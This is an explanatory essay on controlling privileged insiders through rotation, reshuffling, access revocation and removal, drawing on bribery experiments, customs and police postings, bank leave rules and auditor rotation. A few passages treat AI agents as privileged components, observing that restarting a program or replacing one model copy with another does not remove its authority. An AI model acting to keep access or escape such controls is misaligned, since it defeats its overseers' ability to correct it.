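# Rotation, Reshuffling, Revocation and Removal: Keeping Privileged Operators and System Components Under Human Control

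## What it means to keep a privileged operator subordinate

Many organisations depend on people who could do them serious harm, such as those who hold the keys, run the accounts or command the guards. Restricting their access enough to prevent harm would often leave them unable to do their jobs. Among other methods, governments, armies, banks and computer departments control such people by moving them on a schedule, reassigning them unpredictably, withdrawing their access, or removing them from their positions.

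A database administrator might be able to read, alter and delete all of her employer's data, from customer records to payroll. The company could change her position through rotation, reshuffling, revocation or removal.

Under *rotation*, the company moves holders between posts, or replaces them, on a known schedule. For example, an administrator runs the payments database with full powers until 30 June, and a colleague takes over on 1 July, a date both have known for a year. Under *reshuffling*, the company reassigns holders among posts at times or in ways they cannot predict, so she may arrive at work to find that someone else now runs the payments database. *Revocation* ends the validity of a particular access right, though its holder may remain in the post. She is still the administrator, but her credential (a password, key, token or certificate that proves a right of access) no longer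 opens the payments database. *Removal* takes her out of the position altogether.

### The right to command and the power to enforce

The company in this example is the controlling authority, meaning the person or body entitled to grant, change and withdraw an operator's access. The administrator is a privileged operator, a person whose access would let them harm or defy that authority. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar term, *privileged user*, for a user who is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to do what ordinary users may not. By this definition, trust follows from access, whether or not anyone has checked that the person deserves it. NIST's *privilege* entry describes a right that comes from outside its holder, since "an authority" defines it and policy or rules embody it.

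Machines can be in the same position. One of NIST's definitions of a user covers any entity, "human or machine", whose identity the system checks before granting access. A privileged component is a machine, program or AI system whose access would let it harm or defy the controlling authority. AI agents, which act through tools that have their own access, are a recent example.

Formal authority is the recognised right to command or dismiss. Effective power is the ability to make a command or dismissal take effect against resistance. The difference usually goes unnoticed because most people do what their employer tells them. In 2008, San Francisco had formal authority over Terry Childs, the main administrator of its FiberWAN network, but could not make him give up the credentials. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a computer-security monitoring service, he refused even after law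 enforcement had detained him. He eventually gave them directly to the mayor.

### Why the authority cannot simply watch

An employer can't easily avoid all this by supervising closely, because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal (here the company) relies on an agent (the administrator) who knows more about the work and wants somewhat different things. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how control shifts to the better-informed party. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from "real authority", the effective control over decisions.

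In the model an agent looks for a project to recommend, and learns what the candidates are worth with probability *e*. The principal makes her own enquiries and learns the same with probability *E*. Her favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite brings her only α*B* on average, where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how far their interests coincide. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

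*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is what her enquiries cost her in time and effort. Holding the agent's effort fixed, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to *B*(1 − *e*α). If *e* and α are both 0.5, that comes to 0.75*B*. If both are 0.9, it falls to 0.19*B*. A manager thus has least reason to look over the shoulder of the administrator who is most capable and seems most loyal. The model takes α as known. A real manager has to guess it, and one who guesses too high will check too little and so learn nothing that would correct the guess.

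Closer supervision also gives the agent less reason to take the initiative, because the agent's reward for finding things out is proportional to 1 − *E*, the chance that the principal has not already made up her own mind. Aghion and Tirole add several everyday conditions that shift control to the agent while the principal keeps her formal authority, including overload, urgent decisions and multiple superiors. For example, a manager with forty systems to oversee and a deadline on Friday may approve whatever the administrator proposes.

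Their principal can always overrule the agent, however. The agent influences the principal's choice but never resists it, so "real authority" in their sense is weaker than the effective power in the San Francisco case. A database administrator has both real authority and effective power. She can persuade her manager to accept a bad design, which the manager could reverse after learning that it was bad, and she can delete records, which the manager could not restore by overruling her.

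### Who guards the guardians

If one supervisor is not enough, the company can appoint a second to watch the first. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, considers the consequences. The title question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked it about guards set over wives and implied that guards are no more trustworthy than the people they watch. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, each level of guards needs another above it, which is impossible because no society has an infinite supply of guards.

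Hurwicz distinguishes the *legal* strategies that an institution's rules allow from the *illegal* strategies that participants can follow anyway. Both belong to the "true game", and guards succeed in enforcing the rules when the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. The common game theory argument that a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) needs no enforcement therefore holds only if players confine themselves to permitted moves. For example, an administrator can still delete the payroll even if honest work is her best choice among the things her employment contract allows.

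Hurwicz bases his ways out of the regress on what he calls "casual empiricism", everyday observation without statistics, so they show that escape is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens. One way out is to use physical devices that need no human guard, such as those in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by an unauthorised exit. He thought these were perhaps the least important way out, but they matter more in computing, where a credential can expire at a preset time without supervision. Another way out relies on officials he calls "intervenors", who have both the power to discipline others and a conscience that rules out corruption. Voters can also remove supervisors who tolerate bad guards. Finally, ambition can motivate officials to act against corruption. In his example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up the hierarchy until higher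 judicial officials, with careers to advance, set up a sting.

He also imagines a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. No fourth guard is necessary provided that, as Hurwicz stipulates, watching produces honest behaviour. But the three guards could all watch each other as assigned and still agree to split the treasure. Much of the case for rotation and reshuffling is that such agreements are harder to reach and keep when the guards keep changing.

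### Telling the four apart

An employer can easily believe it has used one mechanism when it has used another, or none. It can check by asking what has changed in the post that carries the dangerous access, ignoring titles and salaries.

Suppose the company promotes its administrator to "director of data strategy", with better pay and no access to the databases. This is a mild form of removal, because she stays on the payroll but leaves the post that gave her power. The company may choose it when an outright dismissal could provoke a revolt. The same move would have been rotation if it had happened on a published date, or reshuffling if it had come out of a draw among all the company's administrators. If nobody closes her old accounts, the promotion has changed her formal position but not her effective power.

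An operator suspended with pay has not left her position, because she keeps her title and salary and everyone expects her back unless an inquiry goes against her. If the company closes her accounts during the suspension, it has used revocation. If it only tells her to stay at home, it has used none of the four, because she can still delete a database from there.

Changing an operator's password revokes her access if she does not receive the new one and has no other way in. If she does receive it, the company has only replaced one credential with another, which stops a thief who had copied the old password but leaves her access unchanged. Security engineers also call this "rotation", which is easily confused with rotating the operators themselves. Restarting a server changes even less, because the accounts and permissions come back with the machine. A program that starts up again with the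 same credentials has lost a few minutes of running time but no authority. To remove the program, the company would have to keep it from starting again.

Removing an operator without revoking their access can cause serious harm, as an American criminal case shows. Twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. The contractor discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and fired both brothers in a single online meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a press release of May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m. and had also cut his remote connection by 4:55, when he tried and failed to get in. It alleges that Muneeb, who was still connected,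 blocked other users from a government database at 4:56 and gave the command to delete it, and that he had deleted about 96 databases by 5:52.

The jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. Muneeb had pleaded guilty in April to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's public case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The official accounts differ on how quickly the deletions happened, with the press release spreading them over "several hours", but this does not affect the comparison between the brothers. Their employer fired both in the same meeting but revoked only Sohaib's access. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's publication, blames the exposure on the failure to block Muneeb's access. American employers often revoke access before telling workers they have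 been fired. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) observes that workers may first learn of a dismissal when they cannot log in, and concedes that this is neither generous nor humane.

Even that order has limits, because closing a network account doesn't protect files stored on a laptop in someone's house. The indictment also alleges that Muneeb copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from his company laptop to a USB drive that evening.

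### How the mechanisms work, and what they need

When a new administrator takes over a post, a supplier who bribed the previous one must start again, and the new administrator may report the approach. Researchers have tested this reasoning in bribery experiments. Rotation also limits the time available for fraud, since a scheme that takes eight months to set up does not fit into a six-month posting. However, an administrator who knows when she will be moved also knows how long she has to cover her tracks. Under reshuffling, she does not know the date.

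A successor also examines the books and asks about the account nobody can explain. Some of the benefit comes before the handover, since an administrator who expects a competent stranger to go through her work has a reason not to hide anything in it. The drawback is that the successor needs months to learn what the predecessor knew, and honest mistakes are more likely during that time.

Revocation only takes away an administrator's means of doing harm. She keeps her friends, her grievances and whatever she has already copied. Removal ends her tenure and brings in a successor, but she keeps those means unless the company also revokes her access, which explains the outcome of the Akhter case.

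All four mechanisms depend on having a substitute for the operator. A company cannot move, lock out or dismiss the only person who knows how to run a system without putting that system at risk, and if she alone holds the credentials, the company may be unable to get in at all. Drawing on cases like San Francisco's, the SANS Internet Storm Center advises knowing who has access to what and having several people with access to each system. This reduces the company's dependence on one person but exposes it to several, because each extra person with standing access is another privileged operator.

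The authority must also learn of a problem in time to act. According to the indictment, Muneeb Akhter issued his first command to delete a database about a minute after entering the network, which is too little time for a manager to investigate, decide and act. To prevent harm that fast, the company has to revoke access when an event it controls occurs, such as the dismissal itself, without waiting for evidence of wrongdoing. Rotation and reshuffling depend less on detection because they also move people whom nobody suspects, but a yearly rotation offers little protection against an act that takes an hour.

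Finally, the operator must not control the means of enforcement. If the administrator also runs the directory that stores staff accounts, she can ignore or reverse the company's order to close her account, or lock out the manager who gave it. Somebody else therefore has to control the directory, and that person is a privileged operator too, which raises Juvenal's question again. But if that person can only close accounts, they have less power to abuse than the administrator, because they could cause an outage but could not read or empty the databases.

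## Rotation to break collusion

An importer who bribes a customs officer cannot sue her if she keeps the money and charges the full duty anyway. The bargain usually holds because both expect to do business again, and rotation breaks collusion by removing that expectation. Rotation also has other purposes. Firms change auditors so that a newcomer will find old errors, and rulers move officials to stay in power.

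### Why a corrupt bargain needs a future

Suppose the importer pays the officer a bribe *b* before each shipment, and that undervaluing the shipment costs her *c* in effort and risk. She values the next round's money at *d* times this round's, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1. If she keeps her side of the bargain indefinitely, she gains *b* − *c* in every round, and the whole stream is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to her today. If she takes the bribe and does nothing for it, she gains *b* once and the importer never pays her again. Keeping the bargain therefore pays only if

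(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *b*

which simplifies to *c* ≤ *d·b*. In other words, the favour must cost her no more than the next bribe is worth to her today.

Let *b* be 100, *c* 60 and *d* 0.95. The next bribe is worth 95 to her, so she returns the favour. Suppose her employer has a 10% chance of moving her after each round. The next bribe then arrives only nine times out of ten, so *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The bribe is worth 85.5, which is more than 60, and she still returns the favour. A 40% chance lowers *d* to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The next bribe is then worth only 57, so she does better by cheating, and an importer who can work this out will not pay her. The bargain fails once the chance of a move exceeds about 37% per round.

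That is a very high rate of movement. Five years is the most common interval for rotating customs staff across the European Union, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. An officer who takes one bribe a week will take about 260 in five years. If the chance of a move were spread evenly over that time, it would be about 0.4% per bribe, and *d* would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.946. Even at one bribe a year, the chance would be 20% and *d* would be 0.76, which is still high enough to sustain the bargain.

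The importer can also respond by offering a larger bribe. The smallest bribe that makes the officer keep her word is *c*/*d*, which is about 63 with no chance of a move, 70 with a 10% chance and 105 with a 40% chance. An importer who saves 500 on each shipment will probably pay 105. Rotation therefore tends to stop small deals first, and these are unlikely to be the ones that most worry the controlling authority.

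These calculations treat the officer's move as random, but strict rotation happens on a known date. On her last day the officer loses nothing by cheating the importer, so the importer should not pay her that day. But then she loses nothing by cheating the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day of her posting. Experiments show that people do not reason this way. If they did, any published end date would stop all bribery.

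### Bribery in the laboratory

The effect of rotation is hard to measure in a real office because both sides hide what they do. Governments also tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are already more careful. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, turned the bargain into a game. At the University of Bonn, 54 participants, most of them students, played 30 rounds, half as firms and half as officials.

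In each round the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the currency of the game, and paid a fee of 2 talers if it did. If she accepted, she received three times the offer, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of disqualification, which wiped out everything they had earned. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. The instructions never mentioned bribery. An official who accepted an offer of 6 talers received 18 and gave up 6 if she then made the corrupt decision, so *c* was only a third of *b*, and a lasting relationship could easily support the bargain.

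Abbink randomly re-matched firms and officials in every round and compared them with 18 fixed pairs who had played the same game in an earlier experiment by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner. Re-matched firms offered an average of 1.65 talers per round in bribes, 44% less than the 2.93 talers offered in the fixed pairs. Re-matched officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3% of rounds, two thirds less than the 43.3% in the fixed pairs. Both differences are statistically significant, although Abbink had only nine independent groups of re-matched players.

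Officials also seemed to do less in return for bribes, but this evidence is weaker, and it weakens further when Abbink compares only offers of similar size. Officials did not refuse bribes noticeably more often. They had little reason to, since they could take the money and still make the honest decision, and the firm could not recognise them if the two met again.

Players in the fixed pairs knew that the thirtieth round would be the last, so by the backward reasoning above they should never have exchanged favours. Yet officials in those pairs made the corrupt decision in more than 40% of rounds. Some re-matched officials also returned favours, although they had no relationship to protect. People evidently repay favours out of habit or a sense of fairness as well as calculation, and rotation does not remove the first two motives.

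No government could replace every official after every decision, so the experiment tests a far stronger treatment than any real transfer policy. The random matching also makes the experiment resemble reshuffling as much as rotation. A customs office that assigns each shipment to an officer at random is closer to Abbink's design than one that moves staff between cities every five years.

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, compared firms and officials in fixed pairs with firms and officials who were strangers. In both countries, officials returned favours to strangers less often and more often kept the money without returning the favour. German firms seem to have expected this, because they bribed strangers less often and offered them less. Among Chinese firms the effect was not statistically significant. According to U4, Bühren explains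 this by *guanxi*, a norm of strong reciprocity and trust in Chinese business life, which may lead a firm to expect a favour even from an official it has never met. If so, the Chinese firms were too optimistic, since Chinese officials also cheated strangers more.

*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer inefficient decisions as a result.

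Officials did less for bribers under rotation in all the experiments, but the effect on firms' offers varied. Firms offered less in Abbink's experiment and in Bühren's German sessions, but rotation had no significant effect on Bühren's Chinese firms or on the proportion of firms offering bribes in the experiment by Fisar and colleagues. The rules of the games probably explain part of this variation. When an official can keep a bribe without returning the favour, a firm takes a risk by paying a stranger, and the official has no need to refuse. An official who has committed to returning the favour can avoid the cost of the corrupt decision only by refusing the bribe.

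Firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted them. Fisar and colleagues note that this is consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players usually choose the better option but make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. In this experiment, the number of attempted bribes stayed the same while the harm fell, so counting attempts is a poor way for an authority to judge whether rotation is working.

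### Evidence from real postings

Customs officers are obvious candidates for rotation because they decide how much duty traders owe, often work at remote border posts where supervisors cannot watch them, and in many countries come from the border regions they serve. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated customs staff. Yet U4 found little research on the results, and cites an earlier review by Borges and colleagues that found no field studies, either statistical or based on interviews.

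U4's most dramatic result comes from Moldova, whose customs administration moved 168 people between July and December 2002. After moving 80% of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul, the administration reported that the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. This fits the theory that newcomers had no corrupt deals to honour. But the administration was reporting on its own policy and did not compare Cahul with an office where staff stayed. Newcomers may also collect more for a while because they know headquarters is watching. A survey in Kenya is even weaker evidence, because it recorded opinions and did not measure revenue. About 70% of its 107 respondents, who worked in customs, agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection.

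China offers a much larger test. Its imperial dynasties barred civil servants from serving in their home provinces and usually moved them every three years, and the Communist Party still transfers senior officials between provinces, partly to separate them from local networks. Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* examined whether provinces with more outsiders in charge punished more corrupt officials between 1998 and 2013. Members of a province's standing committee, its highest decision-making body, counted as outsiders if they had spent more of their career outside the province than inside it when they joined. On average, outsiders held about 20% of the seats in Shanghai and Liaoning and 62% in Hainan.

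The share of outsiders had no significant effect on how many senior officials the Party disciplined or prosecutors investigated. The estimate for Party discipline is fairly precise, since Zeng's coefficient and its margin of error imply that 20 percentage points more outsiders would add at most about 0.2 cases per 10,000 public employees, compared with an average of 4.5. Signals from Beijing mattered more, as provinces disciplined about 0.39 more senior officials per 10,000 employees after the Party's central discipline body issued its longest annual communiqué (4,468 words) than after one of average length.

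However, Zeng measured punishment, while the argument about bargains concerns bribery. If outsiders took fewer bribes and also pursued corrupt colleagues harder, fewer officials would offend but a larger share of offenders would be punished, so the number of cases might not change. Zeng tried to control for the underlying level of corruption, but used rough, indirect measures such as revenue from land sales. The study also still counts an official as an outsider after eight years in a province, when he may know everybody. It gives good reason to doubt that newcomers enforce the rules more vigorously, but much less reason to conclude that they are as easy to bribe as locals.

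### When the network moves too

The calculation with the customs officer assumed that a move ends her bargain with the importer, and that her conduct in the old post doesn't affect what she can earn in the new one. Both assumptions can fail. If her successor belongs to the same network, the importer can carry on as before. If traders at her next post hear how she treated the last ones, she also loses their bribes by cheating, and *d* rises back towards 0.95 however often she moves.

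Begović and Mijatović, whose study U4 summarises, found that rotation was ineffective in Serbian customs in the 1990s because corrupt networks were strong enough to adapt quickly to new border crossings. In a customs division in Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation failed to stop corruption because the division had copied bribery practices from other divisions, so an officer arriving from one of those divisions would already have known them.

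Family, friendship and community networks may be especially hard to break, because these ties predate the posting and outlast it. Replacing one copy of an AI model with another is a more extreme case of the same problem, since both copies have the same weights. Rotation can even spread corruption. Della Porta and Vannucci, also cited by U4, describe how officials who know how to set up corrupt networks may take that knowledge to places that did not have it.

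Brokers can also keep bribery going when officials move. Suppose it costs 500 to get to know a new customs officer well enough to bribe her safely. If ten importers each had to do this, they would spend 5,000 in total every time the officer changed, and most might give up. A customs broker who stays in the port can spend the 500 once per officer and charge each importer 50 plus a commission. In Bayar's model, which U4 describes, rotation can therefore increase corruption through intermediaries under some conditions. Such intermediaries are common in customs because traders routinely hire brokers and logistics firms for legitimate reasons. Bayar proposes rotating officials so often that even a broker cannot recover the cost of befriending them.

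### When postings have a price

The person who assigns posts may sell them. According to research cited by U4, customs officers in Benin paid bribes to move to lucrative posts and then stepped up their own corruption, partly to recover the money. Fjeldstad suggests that even an officer who paid no bribe for her post may take as much as she can from it if she does not know what the next one will offer. Short postings make long-term collusion with traders harder to sustain, but they give her no reason to refrain from extorting money from every trader she deals with.

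Senior officials can also use transfers to punish subordinates who resist corruption. Most Turkish police officers in a study by Onder felt that their superiors often applied the rotation policy unfairly, and one admitted to getting a fake health report to avoid a transfer he considered a political demotion.

To prevent such abuses, the World Customs Organization recommends a transparent policy without favouritism. But full transparency can also help criminals. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminal groups, who could then find out which officers were working where. Publishing the schedule would have given them the same information. An authority can reduce both risks by publishing the rule for assigning posts while keeping the result unpredictable, as in a public draw, though this would be reshuffling rather than rotation.

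In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested another way of limiting discretion in a two-year experiment with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. They divided tax areas, known as circles, into groups of about ten. In randomly chosen groups, inspectors learned at the start of the year that they would choose their next postings in order of performance, starting with the inspector whose circle had improved most. The other groups kept the existing system, in which connections and managers' preferences often decide postings.

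Tax revenue was about 5% higher than in the comparison groups in the first year and about 9% higher in the second. The promise alone produced these gains, which shows that inspectors will work hard for a good posting and helps explain why officials elsewhere will pay for one. Because the inspectors had not yet moved, the gains do not show that a new inspector is harder to bribe than an old one. The ranking came from recorded tax figures, so superiors had less opportunity to sell postings.

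The scheme may still have rewarded some inspectors with better opportunities for corruption. The best performers tended to choose larger circles, and collusion between inspectors and taxpayers is thought to be widespread in Punjab. If larger circles bring larger bribes, inspectors who collected tax honestly one year could earn a post where they could take more in bribes the next. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism can motivate better work now through the future "rents" of a post, meaning what it yields beyond ordinary pay.

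### What local knowledge is worth

When a customs officer leaves a port after years there, the office loses her knowledge of which importers tend to under-declare and whom to call when a document looks wrong. Her replacement has to learn this, and the office also pays for relocation and training. In El Salvador, poor planning of a customs rotation apparently left some staff without the access they needed, causing widespread delays. Masake's study of the Namibian police, cited by U4, found that respondents thought rotation worked against corruption but the force seldom used it because of the cost. The loss of expertise is likely to be greatest where qualified people are scarce, as auditors and accountants are in some customs services.

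Senior police officers in the Indian state of Rajasthan thought that transfers did more harm than good. A third of the officers in ordinary stations moved within 18 months. Politicians frequently imposed the transfers, allegedly often for partisan or corrupt reasons, and officers who expected to leave soon had little incentive to build trust with local people. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested a planned freeze on transfers of at least two years, as one of several reforms in an experiment covering 162 police stations.

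The freeze had no robust effect, but the police implemented it poorly, so the experiment did not properly test the benefits of staying put, such as local knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues point out that station chiefs had good reason to undermine reforms that reduced their autonomy. Another failed reform, itself a form of rotation, required chiefs to share out duties within the station according to a posted schedule, which would have stopped them from giving their favourites the best assignments. Middle managers who are relied on to carry out a rotation may therefore quietly keep the old arrangements.

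In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues avoided relying on these managers. They promised police in reserve barracks that good performance at sobriety checkpoints would earn them a transfer to a desirable station, and the promise had very large effects. As in Punjab, the prospect of a better posting motivated people, which is a different benefit from breaking up corrupt relationships.

The Punjab experiment gives a better indication of how much moving people disrupts their work. Revenue gains persisted after inspectors moved to their new postings, and Khan and colleagues found no sign that reassigning inspectors reduced revenue. Part of the persistence may be mechanical, since a property that an inspector adds to the tax roll is still taxed after he leaves. The inspectors also moved within a single district and did the same job in each circle. A database administrator who takes over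 an unfamiliar system has much more to learn, and her mistakes could do more damage.

In Abbink's game, average earnings, including the damage from corrupt decisions, rose from 29.59 talers per round in the fixed pairs to 32.22 under re-matching. These figures don't include the cost of moving people, so rotation would have produced a net loss if it had cost more than roughly 2.63 talers per person per round, or about 9% of earnings in the fixed pairs. Officials in those pairs made the corrupt decision in 43% of rounds. In an office where corruption is much rarer, rotation would prevent less harm, but each move would cost just as much.

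Begović and Mijatović reach a similar conclusion about customs. Despite the failures in Serbia, they judge rotation generally effective against corruption, but because it has operational costs, they advise governments to give it priority where corruption is high. Some agencies adjust the length of postings to the risk of corruption. Italy's customs agency uses shorter postings for riskier roles, and Ukraine set up ten mobile units to deal with customs corruption and planned to change all their personnel every month.

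## Compulsory leave and auditor rotation as means of detection

Rotation separates a corrupt customs officer from the importer who keeps paying bribes. It can also expose a bank clerk who steals alone, because somebody else has to do her work. Many frauds need regular attention from the person who runs them. A stand-in who doesn't know about the fraud won't provide it, and the records soon stop making sense. A clerk who expects a stand-in to go through her work may decide that the theft isn't worth attempting.

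### A ledger entry that needs its author

Suppose a payments clerk transfers 50,000 of her bank's money to her own account. The books have to balance, so she records the sum as a payment in transit to another bank. Genuine payments clear within days, and each morning the bank's system lists any more than ten days old. Every week or so she cancels the entry and makes it again with a new date, so it never appears on the list. A manager who checks the account sees one ordinary payment in transit.

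The clerk renews the entry on a Friday and goes on holiday. If she is away for one week, she returns on the tenth day and renews it again just in time. If she is away for two, the entry appears on the list on the second Tuesday. Her stand-in, without needing to suspect anyone or know anything about fraud, rings the other bank to ask what happened to the money. The other bank has no record of it. The clerk will not be back for another six days, which gives her own bank time to trace the payment to her account.

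The scheme would have gone undetected if the clerk had been able to log in from her hotel, if she had been able to persuade her stand-in by telephone to re-date an item, or if nobody had worked through her list while she was away.

Some frauds need no upkeep. If a clerk sets up a fictitious supplier and the system pays its small monthly invoice automatically, the fraud can continue undetected while she is on leave. And because leave has a known date, the first clerk could borrow 50,000 for a fortnight, clear the entry before she goes and take the money again when she returns. Ordering leave at short notice would make that harder.

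### Two weeks without access

In December 1996, after what it described as "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities", the US Federal Reserve advised the banks it supervises to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) states that most frauds and embezzlements need the wrongdoer's continual presence, but gives no figures to support this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and examines banks, similarly says in a manual quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?* that an embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and answer questions from customers and colleagues.

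The detailed guidance, which the Federal Reserve last revised in October 2025, closes the gaps in the clerk's case. The bank must block the absent employee's remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out her instructions, and have someone else process her daily work. These measures in effect combine a short rotation with a temporary revocation. The absence must also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, so two weeks is only a minimum. If the list in the example had shown only payments more than twenty days old, the clerk would have been back in time to avoid detection.

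The Federal Reserve gives particular attention to staff in trading and wire transfers, including those who also reconcile accounts. A trader who reconciles her own trades can record a false trade and then confirm that it matches. A bank may rotate assignments instead of requiring leave, and the Federal Reserve suggests continuous rotation for smaller institutions that would find long absences a burden.

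Managers may grant exceptions if they document them and inform the internal auditors. This is sensible, but the employee a bank feels least able to spare for two weeks may also be the one whose work nobody else understands.

The two-week absence is expected but not legally required. According to BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*, no law or Federal Reserve regulation covers bank employees' vacations. If a bank falls short of two weeks, the FDIC tells its examiners to encourage the board to review and approve the policy and its exceptions every year, according to BankersOnline's *Bankers' Time Off*.

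### What detected frauds can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of people who defraud their own employers. The latest edition of its "Report to the Nations", *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases. The median loss was $65,000 at organisations with job rotation or mandatory vacations and $128,000 at those without. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months with such a policy and 12 months without one.

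These are large differences, but the policy may not have caused them. Only 27% of the victim organisations had it, and they probably differed from the rest in other ways. They tended to be larger, since 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees had the policy, compared with 8% of smaller ones. Size itself can't explain much of the gap in losses, because the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. But larger organisations were also more likely to have every other control. 85% of them had a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 24% of small ones.

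An employer that insists on leave probably also reviews work carefully and carries out surprise audits. ACFE compared 18 controls in the same way and found lower median losses with each. Organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself, so the comparison must partly reflect how well organisations are run in general.

The choice of cases also limits the data. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and used only completed investigations. The data therefore omit frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that compulsory leave deterred. If the policy pushed careful thieves towards schemes that need no upkeep and are never discovered, recorded losses would fall while real losses might not. The opposite bias is also possible, since a policy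 that deterred mainly small frauds would raise the median loss among those that remained. Because ACFE combines job rotation with compulsory leave, its figures cannot be used to tell which of them matters.

ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused to take vacations, compared with $104,000 across all cases. This fits the theory that such people stay at work to protect a fraud. However, someone hiding a larger theft has more reason to stay, so the size of the fraud may explain the refusal. Many honest people also skip vacations because their team is short-staffed or they like their jobs.

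Compulsory leave also depends on an honest stand-in. Among the cases for which ACFE gives the number of perpetrators, nearly half involved two or more. The median loss was $324,000 with three or more perpetrators and $55,000 with one. If the clerk's stand-in sits at the next desk and takes a share, he will renew the entry for her. A stand-in from another branch is less likely to be an accomplice but will know less about what a normal entry looks like.

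### Changing the partner or changing the firm

A stand-in who covers for two weeks sees only the work that falls due in that time. External auditors, the outside accountants who check whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view of its finances, examine a whole year's accounts, and a new auditor may also find errors that the previous one overlooked or tolerated. External auditors are guards in Hurwicz's sense, and rotation lets each one inspect the previous one's work.

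A company can change either the audit partner, who leads the work, or the whole audit firm. In partner rotation, another partner at the same firm takes over, usually with much of the same team and all of the files, whereas in firm rotation a competing firm starts afresh.

The United States requires only partner rotation. It set a limit of seven years in 1978, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut this to five after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*). In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, invited comments on firm rotation. Most of the 684 letters it received opposed it, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the board from requiring firm rotation.

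The European Union requires rotation of both the audit firm and the audit partner at "public-interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Since June 2016 the basic limits have been ten years for the firm and seven for the partner. Governments have repeatedly changed their minds about firm rotation. South Korea introduced it in 2006 and dropped it in 2010, and Spain had also dropped it before the EU rules reinstated it.

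Changing the audit firm reduces conflicts of interest that remain when only the lead partner changes. A new partner from the same firm who reports a serious error in last year's accounts embarrasses a colleague and exposes the firm to blame, whereas a partner from a competitor has no such reason to keep quiet. An audit firm also wants to keep the client's fees, whichever partner leads the work. It has less to gain by pleasing the client if the law will end the relationship anyway. However, changing the firm loses more of the old auditors' knowledge than changing the partner does. Outside evaluators of AI developers face a similar trade-off if they need a long time to understand the systems they examine.

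### Does a new auditor see more or less?

Supporters of rotation argue that familiarity makes auditors less sceptical. An auditor who has worked with the same finance director for years may come to trust her explanations and repeat last year's checks without asking whether they still make sense. Opponents reply that a newcomer misses errors while learning the business. A newcomer may not know, for example, that one warehouse always overstates its stock in December. An auditor who must leave soon also has less reason to learn such things.

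Researchers can't count the errors that auditors miss, so they rely on indirect measures of audit quality. Many use accruals, the income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment. Managers estimate many of these, so unusually large accruals may be a sign that they have manipulated profits, though the business may just have had an unusual year.

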